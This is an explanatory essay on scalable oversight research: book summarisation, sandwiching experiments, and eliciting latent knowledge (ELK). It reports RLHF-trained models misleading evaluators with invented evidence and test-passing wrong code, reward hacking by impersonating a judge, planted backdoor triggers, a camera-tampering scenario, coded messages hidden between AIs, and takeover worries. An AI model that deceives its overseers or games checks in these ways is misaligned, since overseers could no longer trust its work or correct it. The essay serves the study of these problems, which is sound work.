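A year later, in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang et al., 2021), an OpenAI team that included Christiano and Leike trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise whole novels, a task that raters couldn't judge quickly by themselves. The team used decomposition of the kind proposed for amplification. The model first summarised short passages, then summarised groups of those summaries, typically 10 to 13 at a time, and repeated this until it had one summary of the whole book.

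A rater judging a summary of other summaries read only those summaries, so raters did not need to know the book. Wu and colleagues estimated that each judgement would have cost more than 50 times as much if raters had needed to read the whole book first. The method produced believable summaries of books hundreds of thousands of words long.

The model matched the quality of human-written summaries on only about 5% of books, although it did much better than a version trained only to imitate people. Its summaries included important events but often left out important details or missed the broader context.

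Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* is a useful example because it came out too late to be in the training data. The best human summary covers his childhood, his marriage and the strain politics put on it, then his campaign for president. The RLHF model's best summary begins with him winning the presidency, then lists policies and crises. The imitation model's best summary introduces a woman called Laura who has breast cancer, without explaining who she is.

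Raters at the higher levels couldn't see what the lower summaries had left out. Wu and colleagues noted that a person with the whole tree of summaries can trace a surprising statement back to the passage it came from. This helps with false statements but not with omissions, because the summary contains no statement to trace.

It isn't clear that the raters caused the shortfall, though. The model could read only 2,048 tokens at a time, and its reward for summarizing one passage didn't depend on how useful that summary was at the next level. Either limitation could explain why it missed the broader context. The experiment therefore doesn't show that raters approved bad work. It is mainly useful as a partial success against the worry that evaluation would take too much human time. Anyone can judge a summary of a novel after reading the novel, and decomposition made this much faster. The experiment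 provides less evidence about the worry that evaluation would be too difficult for people, because a simple program split each book and nobody had to work out how to split a hard question.

### People accepting more wrong answers after RLHF

Wen and colleagues could compare people's ratings with known right answers before and after RLHF, which the earlier projects mostly could not do. In their reading task, a model had to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for its choice. In their programming task, it wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed all the tests in a set, 34 on average.

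Wen and colleagues tried two reward models for the reading task. One had learned from people's judgements of similar answers and arguments, and the other from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare replies from two chatbots. There were too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model for the programming task, so the researchers studied how people check programs. People mostly wrote two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests in the set.

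This crude reward matched people's verdicts surprisingly well, with a correlation of 0.59 (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship). Two people's verdicts correlated with each other at 0.63, while people's verdicts correlated with actual correctness at only 0.49. People's verdicts thus followed their usual shortcut more closely than they followed the truth, which is the kind of weakness that training can exploit.

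The evaluators didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF. For the reading task, 35 freelancers had three minutes per question and could see the passage. For the programming task, ten students had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
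|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward specific to the task | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, reward from Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | Up 18.3 points |

In all three cases, people approved more of the output than before, although it was hardly more correct. In the first case, their judgments were wrong more often than random guesses would have been.

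If correctness stayed exactly the same, the first two columns of figures imply that nearly all the extra mistakes in the second and third cases came from accepting wrong outputs. In the first case, about a third came from rejecting right ones, so training seems to have made answers harder to judge in general, as well as making wrong ones more convincing.

After RLHF, the model defended wrong answers in the reading task with invented or cherry-picked evidence and consistent but untrue arguments. Its programs became harder to read and contained fewer of the errors people usually look for. Some were wrong but passed every test their human evaluator had written.

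### How far these results go

This case supports the claim that training on ratings can produce output that misleads the raters more strongly than the others do. A bad reward model alone can't explain the results, because people saw the output and approved of it.

But evaluators had only three minutes, which is too short to carefully read passages averaging about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words. Groups of three to five people with no time limit produced the right answers, so people could judge these questions well if they had long enough. Wen and colleagues therefore found strong evidence for the worry that careful evaluation takes too much time, but not for the worry that extra time doesn't help.

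The models may also have had little chance to improve at the tasks themselves. The reading model was a version of Llama 2 with seven billion parameters. Llama 2 was built to read 4,096 tokens at once, so it probably couldn't take in many of the passages whole. A model that can't read the whole passage can improve its arguments much more easily than its answers. The programming model got no reward for passing the harder tests, so training didn't push it to write programs that would pass them. A more capable model with a better reward might become both more correct and more persuasive, and it's uncertain whether people would then make more mistakes or fewer.

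Wen and colleagues also found that people became more confident in their wrong verdicts, but this result deserves less weight for the programming task because its payments rewarded claiming confidence. An unsure verdict earned $2, while a fully confident one earned $9 if right and $1 if wrong, so even a pure guess averaged $5. Wen and colleagues warned against treating the confidence ratings as real probabilities. The payments were the same before and after RLHF, so they probably don't explain the rise in accepted mistakes.

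In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues measured reward hacking that followed a similar pattern. Impersonating the judge would fool few people, though, so their result is better evidence about AI judges than about human ones.

### The failures nobody would notice

The robot hand shows that this failure can happen, but not how often it does. There was no comparison group, such as similar robots judged from several camera angles, and OpenAI didn't report how many tasks went well. Developers are also probably more likely to describe a striking failure than an ordinary success, which would make the problem look more common than it is.

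Reporting bias can also make the problem look rarer than it is. OpenAI could report the false grasp because somebody eventually saw that it was false. If the robot had fooled everyone, the run would have counted as a success. Models that are better at misleading people are less likely to be reported, so a lack of reports about more capable models would be weak evidence that they are honest.

Known right answers remove this second bias, but they restrict researchers to tasks that somebody can already judge. Researchers might avoid this limit by finding signs of misleading output inside the model. Wen and colleagues tried probing, which trains a simple classifier on a network's internal activity. Earlier work had used probing on a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs whenever a certain trigger appeared. Given one flawed program and one sound one, the classifier would pick out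 the flawed one more than 99% of the time.

It did no better than chance on the models that had learned through ordinary RLHF to mislead people. A behaviour that researchers plant, with its own trigger, may leave a much clearer trace than one a model picks up gradually from its ratings. If the model has learned only which kinds of argument people accept, it may have no internal sign that an answer is wrong. Detectors that work on planted deception therefore may not work on the kind Christiano forecast.

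## The 2021 proposal to align narrowly superhuman models

Researchers can catch a model misleading its raters only if someone else can judge its work better than the raters can. In March 2021, Ajeya Cotra, who worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy but was speaking for herself, proposed a research programme based on this fact. She argued that the field should practise on large models that already knew more about some subject than the people training them. She thought supervising such a model was a small version of the eventual problem of supervising AI that is better than nearly everyone at nearly everything.

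### Health advice from GPT-3

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, is a language model that had been trained on a vast amount of text about symptoms and remedies. Cotra thought it could probably give better health advice than strangers on Reddit or Facebook. But it had been trained only to continue text plausibly, so when someone asked about a rash, it might write what a random internet user would have replied. This is the version of the worry in which a model has an ability but doesn't use it. Cotra asked how people who understand less about illness than GPT-3 does could get its best advice, and how they could tell that they had.

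She called such models narrowly superhuman, meaning that they are, or could be, better than some group of people at a particular task. The group can be non-experts, such as workers on Mechanical Turk.

One commenter pointed out that this assumes GPT-3 has the knowledge in a usable form. It might have a fairly accurate picture of medicine but not show it because it is imitating people who don't. Or it might have learned only what people tend to write about their health, with no way to tell good advice from nonsense. In the second case, no training method could bring out the good advice, and the developers would have to supply the medical knowledge themselves. The commenter guessed that the truth was somewhere in between.

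AlphaGo Zero is superhuman in a much stronger sense, since it beats everyone at Go and probably makes moves that top players couldn't recognise as good. Cotra still thought it was a poor system for practising alignment, because enough training on wins and losses brings out all of its ability without anyone judging its moves. She wanted "fuzzy" tasks, such as giving advice or writing stories. No program can score these tasks, and a model may be able to do them better than people can demonstrate or recognise.

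### What would count as a project

Cotra suggested choosing a fuzzy task that a current model could probably do better than some group of people, and then doing three things.

1. Training method: find a way for those people to train the model to do the task better than they could, and ideally better than they could recognise without help. The method shouldn't depend on the researchers' own knowledge of the subject.
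2. Scalability: argue or demonstrate that people wouldn't have much more work to do if the model were 10 or 100 times larger, or if each task took 10 or 100 times as long.
3. Checks for bad behaviour: study the trained model, look for faults such as lying, and remove them.

She knew of no paper that had done all three. Even in OpenAI's 2020 work on summarising Reddit posts, the raters could judge the summaries.

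Cotra thought projects could qualify to different degrees, and she preferred those where the right training signal was less obvious. Researchers should start from an existing model, preferably one with far more than a billion parameters. Training a bigger one, such as GPT-4, wouldn't count. Self-driving cars mostly didn't qualify either, because simple measures such as the distance to other cars and the smoothness of the ride probably provide enough of a training signal. The trained model should also be noticeably useful. Cotra didn't want researchers to build products, but she thought a useless result would probably mean they had picked too easy a problem.

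### How sandwiching works

Cotra's most concrete suggestion was sandwiching. Researchers pick a task at which the model is more capable than one group of people but less capable than another. They then try to help the less capable group train the model as well as the more capable group could. Her examples were writing short programs, answering long questions about economics or physics, and translating between English and French with people who barely know one of the languages.

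The programming example would go roughly like this. Expert software engineers write sample solutions to simple puzzles and give feedback on the model's attempts, and the researchers train one copy of the model on this material. This copy is the reference. It shows what the model can do under good supervision. The researchers then take a fresh copy and hand it to people who can't code. These people may use any help that doesn't come from the engineers. Cotra listed several kinds:

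- other models that explain technical terms or find and summarise relevant material
- splitting the judgement among many people, as in amplification
- having the model justify its work in simpler terms, perhaps in a debate
- training the workers and separating their good judgements from their mistakes.

At the end, both copies attempt new puzzles, and the engineers return to grade the answers. Suppose the reference copy solves 80% of the puzzles and an untrained copy solves 30%. The experiment could then have several outcomes.

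| Puzzles the second copy solves | Solutions the non-coders believe are right | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 78% | 80% | Success |
| 45% | 50% | Failure, which the non-coders can see |
| 45% | 90% | Failure, which only the engineers can see |

The last row is the most worrying, because a developer without engineers would have released that model. Wen and colleagues later found a similar problem, with people accepting more faulty programs from a model after RLHF than before.

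The design works only if the engineers have no part in training the second copy. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who commented on the post, expected many readers to miss this requirement, and Cotra replied that she should have stressed it more. Researchers could easily break it by accident. They would bring coding expertise into the training if they used a helper model trained on engineers' code reviews, or if a researcher who can code dropped the methods that produce bad programs.

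Sandwiching therefore gave amplification and debate a common test with a clear standard. In her translation example, debate would be worth using if it helped people who know no French train a translator about as good as one trained by bilingual people. The weak-to-strong experiments of 2023 kept this design but replaced the non-experts with a weak model.

### The case against the alternatives

Cotra sorted existing alignment research into three kinds and thought hers had an advantage over each.

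Conceptual research, such as Christiano's and most of MIRI's, was pen-and-paper work towards a complete solution. It required an unusual sort of taste, and funders and reviewers struggled to judge whether a given paper was progress, whereas an experiment with a reference model gives a result that outsiders can check. Work with gridworlds and other small games showed problems such as reward hacking in miniature, but Cotra doubted that the remedies would carry over to large systems, where researchers have to deal with messy details they didn't foresee. Ordinary machine learning research on making models reliable or interpretable used realistic networks but seldom considered models with more knowledge than their overseers.

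She also thought this kind of work could grow. Much of it was software engineering and managing contractors, and she guessed that a strong general programmer could retrain for it in six to twelve months. It might eventually make up 1% or even 5% of all machine learning activity, because every new model would bring new tasks to practise on.

Cotra hoped the work would reduce the danger from advanced AI by building practical skill in collecting human feedback, by making AI advisers more helpful by the time the most dangerous systems arrived, and by offering some chance of finding or testing a lasting solution. Hubinger found the third reason much more convincing than the first two, since he thought those benefits would probably come anyway. His criticism is fair for human feedback in general, because RLHF is now a standard part of making chatbots, but less fair for sandwiching, which requires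 training a model without the best raters available. Companies have no commercial reason to do that.

### Objections that Cotra answered

Cotra admitted that her projects weren't designed to find or prevent a treacherous turn, in which a model behaves well only during training and does serious harm later. But she argued that hardly any other research was either, apart from some of the conceptual work, and that much of the risk from AI came from more ordinary failures. She also expected milder forms of treachery to appear first, in models too weak to do much damage, and thought that people who worked closely with large models would be well placed to study them.

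That last reply is a prediction that sandwiching can't check, because a model that behaves well while being tested would satisfy the engineers as easily as the non-coders.

Other readers might suspect that Cotra was presenting product development as safety research, but she pointed to three differences. A company would often get better results by making the model bigger, which her rules excluded. It would also choose easy tasks and hire the best overseers, whereas sandwiching deliberately makes the job harder. And it would use tricks that work for only one product, while she wanted methods that work across subjects and for much larger models. She thought that if Christiano hadn't led the 2020 human-feedback paper for safety reasons, probably nobody would have produced one as good for another year.

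She took more seriously the worry that impressive demonstrations would draw money into AI and speed it up. She replied that the world was spending tens of billions of dollars a year on AI, about a hundred times as much as on the safety work she had in mind. An extra dollar spent on that work would therefore have to attract about $100 of other investment to speed up AI by the same proportion as it enlarged the safety work. She thought this unlikely when investors were already excited. But she granted that demonstrations attract investors far more than written arguments do, and this lowered her enthusiasm somewhat.

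An editor who recommended the post to readers of the forum LessWrong wasn't persuaded. The editor thought people worried about AI risk had already had a hundred times the effect their numbers would suggest. The arithmetic also treats a 1% increase in safety work as a fair trade for a 1% increase in the speed of AI, which someone who thinks time is very short wouldn't accept.

### Comments from Yudkowsky and Hubinger

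Yudkowsky and Hubinger commented on a draft. Yudkowsky was friendlier than Cotra had expected. He agreed that GPT-3 plainly contained medical knowledge that nobody could get it to apply. But it worried him that nobody knew where in the network this knowledge was, or what GPT-3 was thinking. He believed that everyone would die if that were still true of an AI more capable than people. So he had more hope for methods that find and use the knowledge inside a model than for better ways of applying pressure from outside. Cotra changed the draft to present her formula as one approach among several.

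He considered sandwiching a separate and in some ways more ambitious project. It could test whether a method keeps a model from fooling people who are easy to fool, while people who are harder to fool check the results. He added that the test works only if researchers don't try too many times or use too capable a system. If they tried fifty methods and kept the one that the engineers checking the results liked best, those engineers would in effect have helped train the model.

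Hubinger would have preferred people to work directly on getting models to report everything they know, which is close to what Christiano called ascription universality. He expected that anyone building a good medical adviser would spend most of their time on engineering unrelated to alignment. Cotra answered that a call for honest models would lead people to correct obvious lies and neglect cases where the model knows more than they do. Hubinger said this made him more convinced that her proposal was a good idea, although he still expected a lot of useless product engineering. Both regarded the 2020 summarisation paper as a good example of what they wanted, so their disagreement was mostly about how to describe the work.

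### Wentworth's objection

Wentworth thought that by far the most likely failure was a model whose output looks good to its supervisors without being good. He argued that people can't reliably tell the difference, so a project that measures its success by human feedback has the fault it is supposed to study. He called such projects "completely and totally doomed". He also expected them to do harm, because they would produce the most impressive demonstrations. Output trained to look good to people will also look good to investors and engineers.

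He exempted sandwiching, which he found the most promising part of the post, but he gave an 80% chance that nobody would solve it in a general way without major conceptual progress. He reasoned that people have faced the same problem for centuries. For example, a business owner who needs a contract has to rely on a lawyer who doesn't fully understand what the owner wants. In his view, an owner who is also an expert in contract law usually ends up with a much better contract than an owner and a lawyer produce together. He had seen the same with software, where product designers who could code did far better than those who had to explain what they wanted to an engineer.

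Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that the owner might do as well as the expert after studying the law for a year. That is impractical in ordinary life, but amplification might provide the equivalent by having many copies of the owner share the work. Wentworth saw no reason to expect this, since none of the copies would think for long, and Shah agreed that he had been speaking loosely. Cotra thought too few people had worked on the problem to tell whether it was fairly easy, very hard, or somewhere in between. She also thought that attempts at sandwiching might produce the progress Wentworth considered missing.

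The group of experts answers Wentworth's main objection only for flaws the experts can detect. If a program looks right but doesn't work, the non-coders may approve it, but the engineers will discover the problem when they run it. If the program has a security hole that the engineers would also miss, both copies of the model may write code with the same hole, and the experiment will count as a success.

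Another commenter pointed out that the two groups may differ in their values as well as their knowledge. If most of the raters oppose abortion and most of the experts support it, training the raters' model to agree with the experts is hardly a success. Wentworth didn't think such disagreements mattered much for preventing a catastrophe, but they limit which tasks suit the design. The design works best when both groups want the same thing, such as a program that runs.

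### When nobody is more capable than the model

Sandwiching requires a better judge than the non-experts, but the worry is about a time when no better judge exists. Cotra thought researchers could do most of the work before then. If methods helped groups at several levels of ability, and on many tasks, she saw no particular reason why they would stop working just as models passed the best humans.

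Yudkowsky thought the methods might have worked only because the model couldn't yet understand human psychology in detail, because training had pushed it only gently, or because the AI hadn't changed the world since its training. He wanted researchers to list such conditions whenever they reported a success. Cotra's argument is reasonable for a model slightly better than the best experts, which was the case she had in mind, but it gets weaker as the model's lead over them grows.

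She had three tentative ideas for models that surpass every expert, and illustrated them with a model that picks stocks. Researchers could give professional analysts and ordinary people the best available help and see whether both groups train equally good models. If the help is good enough, it should no longer matter who knew more at the start. Researchers could also compare a model trained by people with one trained on which stocks actually rose over a year. Or they could build tools for looking inside a model, and first test whether the tools help professional Go players learn anything new from AlphaGo Zero. She was willing to use later results as a check in research, but not as the main way to train very capable systems, which might learn to tamper with the instruments that record the results.

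*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) deals with a less extreme case, in which a task is beyond any single expert but several experts each know a part of it. A heart specialist who can't diagnose a patient may still be certain that the problem isn't the heart. Judgements like this, which only rule out one answer, are called complementary labels, and they can be enough to estimate a model's accuracy.

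Suppose each question has K possible answers, and an expert rules out one of the wrong ones, with each equally likely. A model whose accuracy is A gives a wrong answer with probability 1 − A, and that answer is the one the expert ruled out with probability 1/(K − 1). If q is the share of questions on which the model chose the ruled-out answer, then

A = 1 − (K − 1)q.

If a model choosing among four options picks the ruled-out answer 10% of the time, its accuracy is about 1 − 3 × 0.1 = 70%. Nobody needs to know the right answers to make this estimate, but it is less precise than one based on the right answers, and in this case it takes nearly four times as many questions to match that precision. It also requires someone to recognise a wrong answer to each question, so it doesn't help with a task on which no expert can rule anything out.

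### The first test, in November 2022

Nobody had tried sandwiching until Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran a simplified version of Cotra's design at Anthropic, reported in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. The participants talked to a finished model instead of training one, and an answer key replaced the experts.

Participants answered multiple-choice questions from two sets. MMLU contains exam questions for school, university and professional students. QuALITY contains questions about stories of about 5,000 words, and participants had five minutes for each story. Five people worked on each set. They answered 100 questions with a 52-billion-parameter assistant, which they could chat with however they liked, and another 100 without any aid.

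| Who answered | Exam questions | Timed stories |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, votes weighted by confidence | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

A person working with the model did much better than either alone, and closed about two-fifths of the gap between the model and the experts. The "experts" on the stories were people with no time limit, so that half of the experiment concerns the time judging takes, and only the exam questions test whether people can oversee work that is too difficult for them.

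The participants worked out sensible ways to question the model. They asked about each possible answer separately, as a true-or-false question, and restarted the conversation each time so that the model couldn't stick to an earlier mistake. For the stories, they asked for quotations that they could search for in the text. They learned to trust the model on facts and to distrust its long chains of reasoning. They also found that it sometimes accepted their corrections when they were wrong.

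The results for confidence are less encouraging. An overseer needs to know which verdicts to rely on, and confidence was a poor guide to which answers were right. The four people's combined answer reached the highest possible confidence, 99%, on 84 of the 100 exam questions, but only 81% of those answers were right. About 16 of the 22 mistakes on the exam questions therefore came with the highest confidence, as did about 11 of the 14 mistakes on the stories.

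Bowman and colleagues listed several other reasons for caution. Participants saw the right answer after each question, which no overseer of a superhuman model could do, although their accuracy hardly improved. The results also exclude one participant from each group. These two had scored 84% and 89% without help, far above everyone else and above the model. Excluding them fit the design, which needs people who know less than the model, but it left only four people on each task. Multiple-choice questions are also common on the internet, so the model had probably been trained on some. The experiment showed that researchers could do sandwiching with the models of 2022, but it is weak evidence that talking to a model is enough to oversee it.

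### Sandwiching in 2025 and 2026

The gain did not hold up well with more accurate models. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies that followed Bowman and colleagues' work, on subjects where the participants probably knew nothing the model didn't. The second study had more committed participants, gave them more time to check facts with unrestricted internet search, and compared a simple consultation with more structured help. Neither study found an overall advantage for the methods it tested.

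One likely reason is that an accurate model leaves little room for improvement. Suppose each question has two possible answers and the model gets 90 out of 100 right. Someone who overrules it 20 times can't raise the score even if they correct all ten of its mistakes, because they also change ten right answers to wrong ones. If the model gets only 60 right, the same person could overrule it 20 times and gain up to 20 points. The assistant of 2022 was about as accurate as the participants and made different mistakes, which is the easiest case for teamwork. Confirmation bias, the habit of favouring whatever supports one's existing opinion, makes it even harder to overrule a model only when it is wrong.

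Research on teamwork between people and AI suggests the same thing. *READY or Not* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Those studies covered many kinds of system and few were about oversight, but they suggest that Bowman and colleagues' result is the exception.

*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (February 2026) comes closer to Cotra's idea of a fuzzy task. A user without expertise in software guides a model as it writes a product requirements document, which sets out what a new piece of software should do. The user can neither say exactly what they want nor reliably check the result. An expert who took no part in producing the document evaluates it. This nearly matches the example of the designer and the engineer that Wentworth had used to show how hard the problem is. It differs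 from the programming puzzles because the non-expert is the authority on what the document should achieve. The expert can judge whether the requirements are clear and complete, but has to learn from the user whether they are the right ones.

### Cotra's later view

In 2022 Cotra argued in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* that training powerful models on human feedback with only simple precautions would probably end in disaster. A reader asked whether she had given up on her 2021 proposal, since the two seemed to describe much the same kind of training. She replied that she was still fairly optimistic about sandwiching. She had deliberately assumed a naive safety effort in the essay, and she thought that carefully built versions of debate, amplification and recursive reward modelling could make a significant difference, and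 that sandwiching was a way to test them.

The question had become more practical by February 2026, when Cotra noted in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice non-profit, that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all planned to use AI for more of their own safety work. She thought it crucial to work out when people could rely on what these systems produce. Checking everything would slow the work down, but checking less might give the systems enough power to take over. Developers seem to face this choice without the methods that sandwiching was meant to test. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a leading AI company using a scalable oversight protocol in production.

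## Which versions of the worry were kept and which were dropped

In *AI alignment topics*, an undated list of research he wanted to fund, Christiano treated three versions of the worry as separate projects. On cost, he asked how few reward labels a system needs; on missing knowledge, how to train an AI to supply information that helps an overseer evaluate it; and on difficulty, how to combine several fairly good AIs into a better one. The list has no separate entry for withheld ability, although AI companies now give it a lot of attention.

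### Cost became ordinary engineering

Of the 2016 proposals for dealing with the cost of human evaluation, developers kept only the idea of a model that estimates missing rewards, and this became the reward model in RLHF. They mostly ignored semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which an agent sees only some of its rewards. The likely reason, though this is an inference, is that a reward model scores every output, so the agent never has to learn from an episode without a score.

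Christiano told Filan in 2021 that learning from small amounts of data was still valuable, but that he expected it to get easier as AI improved. He was therefore less scared of failing at it than of failing to understand what networks have learned, or failing to use AI to help people evaluate AI.

Models soon began to produce the ratings themselves. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic had people write a short list of principles. A model then compared two replies to the same request and chose the one that better followed a principle. These choices trained a reward model, as human comparisons would. Bai and colleagues used AI ratings to make the model less harmful but still relied on people to judge how helpful it was.

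Someone still has to check whether the AI's ratings are right. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a talk he gave two months after leaving OpenAI, Leike (2024) described the two usual ways to do this. Developers can observe an outcome, for example by running a program, or they can pay better-informed people for better labels, as in sandwiching. He expected neither to keep working, because nobody wants to find out whether an agent's plan would hurt someone by letting the agent carry it out, and eventually there will be no better-informed people to hire.

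Leike suggested making labels by spoiling existing work. For example, someone could take an analysis of a company's debts and change one figure so that a loss looks like a profit. The altered copy is almost certainly worse, so the two versions can be ranked without knowing how good the original was. Leike acknowledged that it is difficult to make the inserted flaws natural. A rater that catches every planted flaw may still miss the kind that models produce on their own.

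In 2026, the worry about cost is mainly about the price of the reliable judgments needed to test AI raters. AI ratings are cheap, but Kenton and colleagues found that a model trained on them can learn to fool the rater.

### From informed oversight to eliciting latent knowledge

In December 2021 Christiano, Cotra and Mark Xu replaced the informed oversight problem with a new one, eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). The Alignment Research Center (ARC) called ELK central to alignment in *ARC's first technical report*. Informed oversight had required an overseer who knows everything the model knows. Under ELK, the overseer doesn't have to discover that knowledge independently, because the model is required to answer questions about it truthfully.

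To explain the problem, Christiano and colleagues described an imaginary building called SmartVault, whose sensors and machinery protect a diamond. An AI system operates the machinery. The system's predictor forecasts what the security camera will show after any sequence of actions. People rate some of these forecast videos, another model learns to predict their ratings, and the system searches for actions whose videos will score well. Many of the sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so they judge by the video alone.

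The search might find a sequence that replaces the diamond with a fake or tampers with the camera, and either way the video would look fine. But to forecast that video, the predictor would have to work out what would happen to the diamond or the camera, so it seems to have the information people need. Adding cameras might help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues didn't want to depend on adding more and more of them to protect the diamond from the system meant to guard it.

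Developers could instead add a reporter, a part of the network that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. They would train it on cases where people are sure of the answer and hope that its answers stay truthful in harder ones. But two very different reporters would do equally well in training. One, a direct translator, translates the predictor's information about the diamond into human terms. The other, a human simulator, predicts what a person would believe after watching the video and gives that as its answer.

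| What happened | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| An obvious theft | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| A theft hidden from the camera | Diamond | No | Yes |

The two reporters give different answers only when a theft is hidden, and people can't label those cases correctly if they miss the theft. If they label one "yes" by mistake, training penalises the direct translator for answering correctly.

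A person can produce correct labels by operating the vault, trying to fool other people, and then recording what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that people could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer who thinks only of numbers 12, 17 and 90 notices nothing. A reporter that simulates this observer gives the wrong answer. But training could still produce a reporter that simulates a person who checks all 100. That reporter would get every training case right and still miss an attack based on physics that nobody understands.

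Christiano and colleagues did their research as a game between a builder, who proposes a training method, and a breaker, who looks for a case in which it fails. They rejected a method if the breaker found a single plausible case, even an unlikely one. This standard makes sense for a method that has to keep working as models become far more capable, but a method that fails it might still work well on an ordinary model. For practical use, they suggested training many different reporters and treating an action as suspect if any of them reported tampering. If a reporter gives an alarming answer that a person watching the video wouldn't have given, it is probably not simulating a person. This reasoning fails if training rewards reporters for being alarming.

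### A prize for new ideas

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited the public to compete in the same game. According to its *ELK prize results*, ARC received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, including 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000. It awarded prizes to proposals that survived all the counterexamples it had already published, then described new counterexamples to them.

One prize-winning idea was to penalise a reporter whose answers change a lot when the world has changed only a little. In one example, a thief steals the diamond behind a screen that shows a film of it. Raising the screen takes one second on the first attempt, and each later attempt takes half as long as the one before. By the tenth, the screen goes up between two frames of the security video. A direct translator gives much the same answer about the ninth and tenth attempts, but a human simulator reports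 a theft nine times and then says that the diamond is safe.

It is hard to measure how much the world has changed. The change in the predictor's internal state may be a poor measure, because a predictor might store its picture of the world as a list of sentences. Adding the word "not" to one of them would be a tiny internal change but could mean that the diamond was gone. The direct translator's answers would then also change sharply in response to small internal changes.

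A more popular idea was to reward a reporter whose answers help a second AI with some task, since true answers should be useful. But the reporter could also help by sending the second AI coded messages, hidden in its choice of words or, if the rules prevented that, in made-up answers to questions people can't check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon.

ARC had hoped to make significant progress by the end of 2022 towards solving ELK, or at least towards understanding why it was hard. It made more progress on understanding the difficulty than on finding a solution. Researchers elsewhere have kept working on ELK, including at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group. Friedl and colleagues (June 2026) were still making the problem statement precise, using diagrams of what causes what and what an agent can observe.

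### Looking for the truth inside a network

Most experiments on ELK look for patterns in a network's activations that track whether a statement is true. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), which doesn't need to be given the right answers.

CCS turns each yes-or-no question into two statements, one for each answer. A probe of the model's activations gives each statement a probability of being true. The researchers first subtract the average activations for all the "yes" statements and all the "no" statements, so that the probe can't just detect which word is there. They then adjust the probe to make this quantity as small as possible across many questions:

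(p_yes + p_no − 1)² + min(p_yes, p_no)².

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its opposite. The second is small when the lower probability is close to zero, which favors confident answers. If the probe gives 0.9 and 0.2, the total is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If it gives 0.5 to everything, the total is 0.25, but it would be zero without the second term.

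Burns, Ye and colleagues tested CCS on six models and ten sets of questions. On average, CCS was about four percentage points more accurate than asking the model directly. It also stayed accurate when the prompt pushed the model towards wrong answers, the result that matters most for ELK.

However, the formula has no term for truth. A probe that gives 0.9 to every true statement and 0.1 to every false one gets the same score as a probe that does the reverse, so someone has to work out which of the two a probe is doing. Other properties also divide statements into opposites. In *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved that arbitrary features can satisfy the formula. When they added a character's opinion to the text, the probe could track that opinion instead of the right answer.

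This is the human simulator problem again, because what a person would believe is usually as consistent as the truth. Burns replied to this sort of concern in an essay published alongside the original paper. He thought a model would contain only a few features that behave so much like truth, and that people could then find out which of them was the truth. That would make the problem much easier, but nobody knows whether very capable models will have only a few such features.

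CCS is now one of several probing methods, and researchers have moved some way from its most ambitious feature, which was that it needed no labels. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that probes trained with a limited number of labels generalise reasonably well. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) tries to improve CCS. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites CCS as evidence that models often have relevant knowledge before they reliably express it. That is a fair use of the 2022 results, but the claim is much weaker than saying that a probe can tell when a model is misleading people.

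Evidence for the stronger claim comes mostly from models that researchers have deliberately made unreliable. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) used models trained to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Probes of the middle layers could usually recover the correct answer even when the model gave a wrong one. But probing failed when Wen and colleagues tried it on models that had learned to mislead people during ordinary RLHF, without researchers planting the errors.

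### Why Christiano and Ought moved on from amplification

No leading AI company appears to be pursuing iterated amplification as a complete training scheme. The 2021 project on summarising books probably came closest on a realistic task, and it used a simple program to split up each book.

Christiano explained his own change of direction to Filan. Amplification requires people to split a task into pieces that the model can also do. But nobody can work out the height of the Eiffel Tower by splitting the question into simpler ones; somebody has to measure it or look it up. A network learns a huge number of such facts in training and can't necessarily repeat the learning process afterward, so splitting up its final answers doesn't give people what it learned from the data.

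He considered a remedy called imitative generalization. Instead of searching for a network, training would search for the reference manual that best helped people make predictions about the training data. People could then use the manual, with help from amplification or debate, to answer questions they couldn't have answered unaided. But a network's knowledge may take the form of a billion numbers describing how atoms move. A text containing them all would be far harder to search for than a network, and someone who had it still couldn't tell from the atoms' positions where the people were.

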